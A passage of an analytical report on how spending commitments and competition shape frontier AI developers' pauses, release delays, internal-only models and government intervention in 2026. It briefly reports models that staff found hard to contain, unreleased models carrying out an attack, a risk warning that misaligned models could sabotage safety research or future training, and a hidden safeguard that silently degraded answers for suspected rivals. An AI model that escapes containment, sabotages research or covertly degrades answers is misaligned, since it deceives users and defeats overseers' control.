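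Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy's reasoning is that if only the careful developers pause, the least careful ones will build the most capable models. GovAI largely accepted this argument. It noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and thought an honest policy better than a promise that nobody expected the company to keep. But it warned that other developers, which had copied the policy, might now copy the change.

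*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic dropped its promise because of financial pressure. The company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, the same month it raised $30 billion. The essay cites a calculation by the data company PitchBook that investors' later valuation of $965 billion requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That is about five to seven times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and a long pause could make that growth impossible.

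The order of events only partly supports this explanation. Anthropic dropped the promise before it agreed to its largest contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX, so those payments were not yet due. It may have expected them, since contracts of this size take months to negotiate. But Anthropic had included its escape clause, which concerned competitors, in 2023, when it was small. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

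Competition and fixed payments also make each other worse, because losing customers to a rival during a pause hurts a developer more if it needs their money to meet its contracts. Kaplan could therefore be entirely sincere about competition even if the growing obligations made him more afraid of it.

Outsiders could never enforce Anthropic's promise to pause, but it gave them a standard by which to judge the company. Now that Anthropic has dropped the promise, they depend more on its own account of what it did. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a spokesperson's statement that the company had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, to improve security. Six days later, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that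 Amodei himself had disclosed a training delay. Anthropic still delayed training at least once after dropping its promise.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and slowing down alone

In July 2026 employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, it asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not ask the signers' own employers to stop first. *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the signatures, shows 1,134 by July 28, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI.

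In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed a plan in three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and finally governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Mowshowitz similarly concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not do most of the pacing on its own.

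AI labs' reluctance to slow down on their own fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to stop together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists the cost of the AI buildout and the fear of losing to China among the obstacles to a slowdown. According to the article, about 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI.

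If every American developer agreed to hold back its new models for a year, none would lose customers to another. But all of them might grow more slowly, and Anthropic would still have to pay for its compute. Their suppliers would have to accept later payments, or the agreement would have to be short enough for the weakest developer to survive it.

Executives at both companies have asked for limits anyway. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that developers could not keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" and wanted mandatory standards, Mink reported in the newsletter The Rundown. On November 30, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to a summary of their post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build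 more capable AI* (2026), the company described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage.

Amodei (2026) published a second essay the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for a law that would require risk assessments and audits and set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points", and would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

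### Why a delayed model leaves few chips idle

A developer that delays one model can use its chips to serve older models or do research. In August, while OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run was on hold, the company used smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

Safety work also uses computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the activity it monitors. At that rate, monitoring models that run on 500 MW of computers would take about another 100 MW. Some of OpenAI's research stopped until engineers could move it to more secure systems, so part of the company's capacity may have been idle for a time.

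To see how much this matters, suppose a developer has 1 GW of computers that would earn $11 billion a year with its newest model, in the middle of the range that Cleanview estimates. Its older model would earn 80 percent as much at first and 40 percent once rivals had moved further ahead. The loss from six months without the new model would be:

| What the chips do | Revenue lost in six months |
|---|---|
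| Serve the older model, early in the delay | $1.1 billion |
| Serve the older model, after rivals have improved theirs | $3.3 billion |
| Nothing | $5.5 billion |

The percentages are invented, but real losses should follow the same pattern as long as enough customers still want the older model. The first months of a delay are fairly cheap, which may be why both companies could afford theirs. A slump in demand for computing would change this, because the developer could not find another use for the chips.

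Anthropic can thus meet its payments if one release is late, but not if revenue grows weakly for several years. A company under pressure to keep revenue growing might test every model for slightly less time, or move a few researchers from safety to products, without ever rushing a particular model in a way that outsiders would notice.

### Models that stay inside the company

Mills reported in Axios on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Both companies have models that are far more powerful than the ones they sell and that staff found difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees are also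 debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This is the most direct link staff have made between revenue and release decisions, but it is a fear about future decisions rather than an account of a release already rushed.

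OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, which supports the point about internal models. Anthropic also warns investors about internal use in its prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the passage, which says that misaligned models could undermine the company's safety research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models.

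Large commitments could make internal use more attractive. The developer is already paying for the chips, and a model that it can't sell can still help build the next one. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its own software. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that its main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A developer could also sell what an unreleased model produces. Mills describes one idea in which developers keep their best models to themselves and offer customers science or mathematics products that rely on those models.

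A company that did this could withhold a model from the public permanently and still profit from it. Counting delayed releases would then overstate the company's caution. A law like the Sanders bill, which would require approval only before release, would not cover the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI also added an alignment test that Astra and similar models must pass before staff may use them. OpenAI set these rules itself, and its leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework.

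Outsiders can check a public model more easily than an internal one. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its 319-page description of the model mentioned a hidden safeguard. If the model classified a user as developing a rival frontier system, it would give worse answers without telling them. Researchers found the passage within hours, and about a day later Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. Outsiders can test a company's internal models only if the company gives them access, and Amodei proposed evaluators for that purpose.

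### The government's direct route

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) puts the early access period at up to 30 days before release.

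On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models worldwide within hours. It restored them on July 1.

The government acted after several companies reported that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. The White House called the problem "very serious" but kept its evidence classified. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the public description, thought the model was working as intended and that other public models could do the same. The administration was in a separate legal fight with Anthropic over the company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the decision was about safety.

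Amazon was one of the companies that complained, and its chief executive took the report to the White House. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and one of its main suppliers of compute, but its contract probably entitled it to minimum payments from Anthropic even if the models came off sale. A supplier with a take-or-pay contract risks less revenue by acting on safety concerns than the developer does.

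Compared with the air permit for xAI's permanent power plant in Southaven, the order was fast and precise:

| | Southaven air permit | Export-control order |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | About seven months | Hours |
| Target | 41 turbines at one site | Two named models, wherever they ran |
| Timing | Before the permanent plant could run | Three days after Fable 5's release |
| Evidence | Public application and hearing | Classified |
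| If officials say no | The site may lack power for any model | The chips can run other models |

The last difference may explain why Anthropic's huge investments didn't protect it. The officials' order left no building unused and put no construction workers out of work. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, and the order seems to have barely affected the company's revenue. Early in the summer, Anthropic reportedly expected $10.9 billion in second-quarter revenue. It brought in $11.56 billion, even though its two best models were unavailable for the last nineteen days of June. The order would have hurt more a year after Fable's release, when more businesses would have relied on the model.

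The order came late for safety oversight. A dangerous model could have done harm in three days, and withdrawing it would have achieved little if someone had stolen the weights. The order also didn't stop Anthropic from training new models, and American employees could in principle have kept using the two models it covered. Developers couldn't have prepared for the order, because no published test defined what would lead to a withdrawal.

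The government soon intervened before a release as well. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Tech Brew, citing a memo by Altman, reported that officials were "approving access customer by customer". Lawfare's analysis calls this a licensing system in practice, despite the wording of the June order. Unlike the power, pollution and construction permits, the system covers the models themselves, but officials have published no rules for it that a developer or the public could use to challenge a decision.

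### How far the 2026 cases test the claim

Only a few release decisions bear on this question, and two companies made nearly all of them. In each case, the developer could afford to wait. No known release delay lasted three months, and neither company was close to default when it made these decisions. Freedman told Axios that market pressure would help determine how long such pauses last.

Release delays became more common in 2026 while spending commitments grew, but the models also became more dangerous, which could explain the delays. OpenAI took 27 days to prepare Astra for release. It might have taken 60 without such large commitments, but only someone who had seen its internal discussions could tell.

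These cases also do not separate the effect of fixed payments from that of competition, because both grew during the year. A coordinated slowdown would help distinguish them. If developers stopped resisting delays once their rivals had agreed to the same ones, competition was probably the main cause, whereas continued resistance would make fixed payments the more likely reason. Google is another useful comparison because it faces the same rivals but can pay for its data centers with advertising revenue.

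The most important gap in the evidence concerns releases that were not delayed. Developers announce when they hold back a model, which can help their reputation. They have much less reason to announce that testers asked for another month and executives refused. Evaluators working inside the companies could record such requests and their outcomes, if their contracts let them publish the results.
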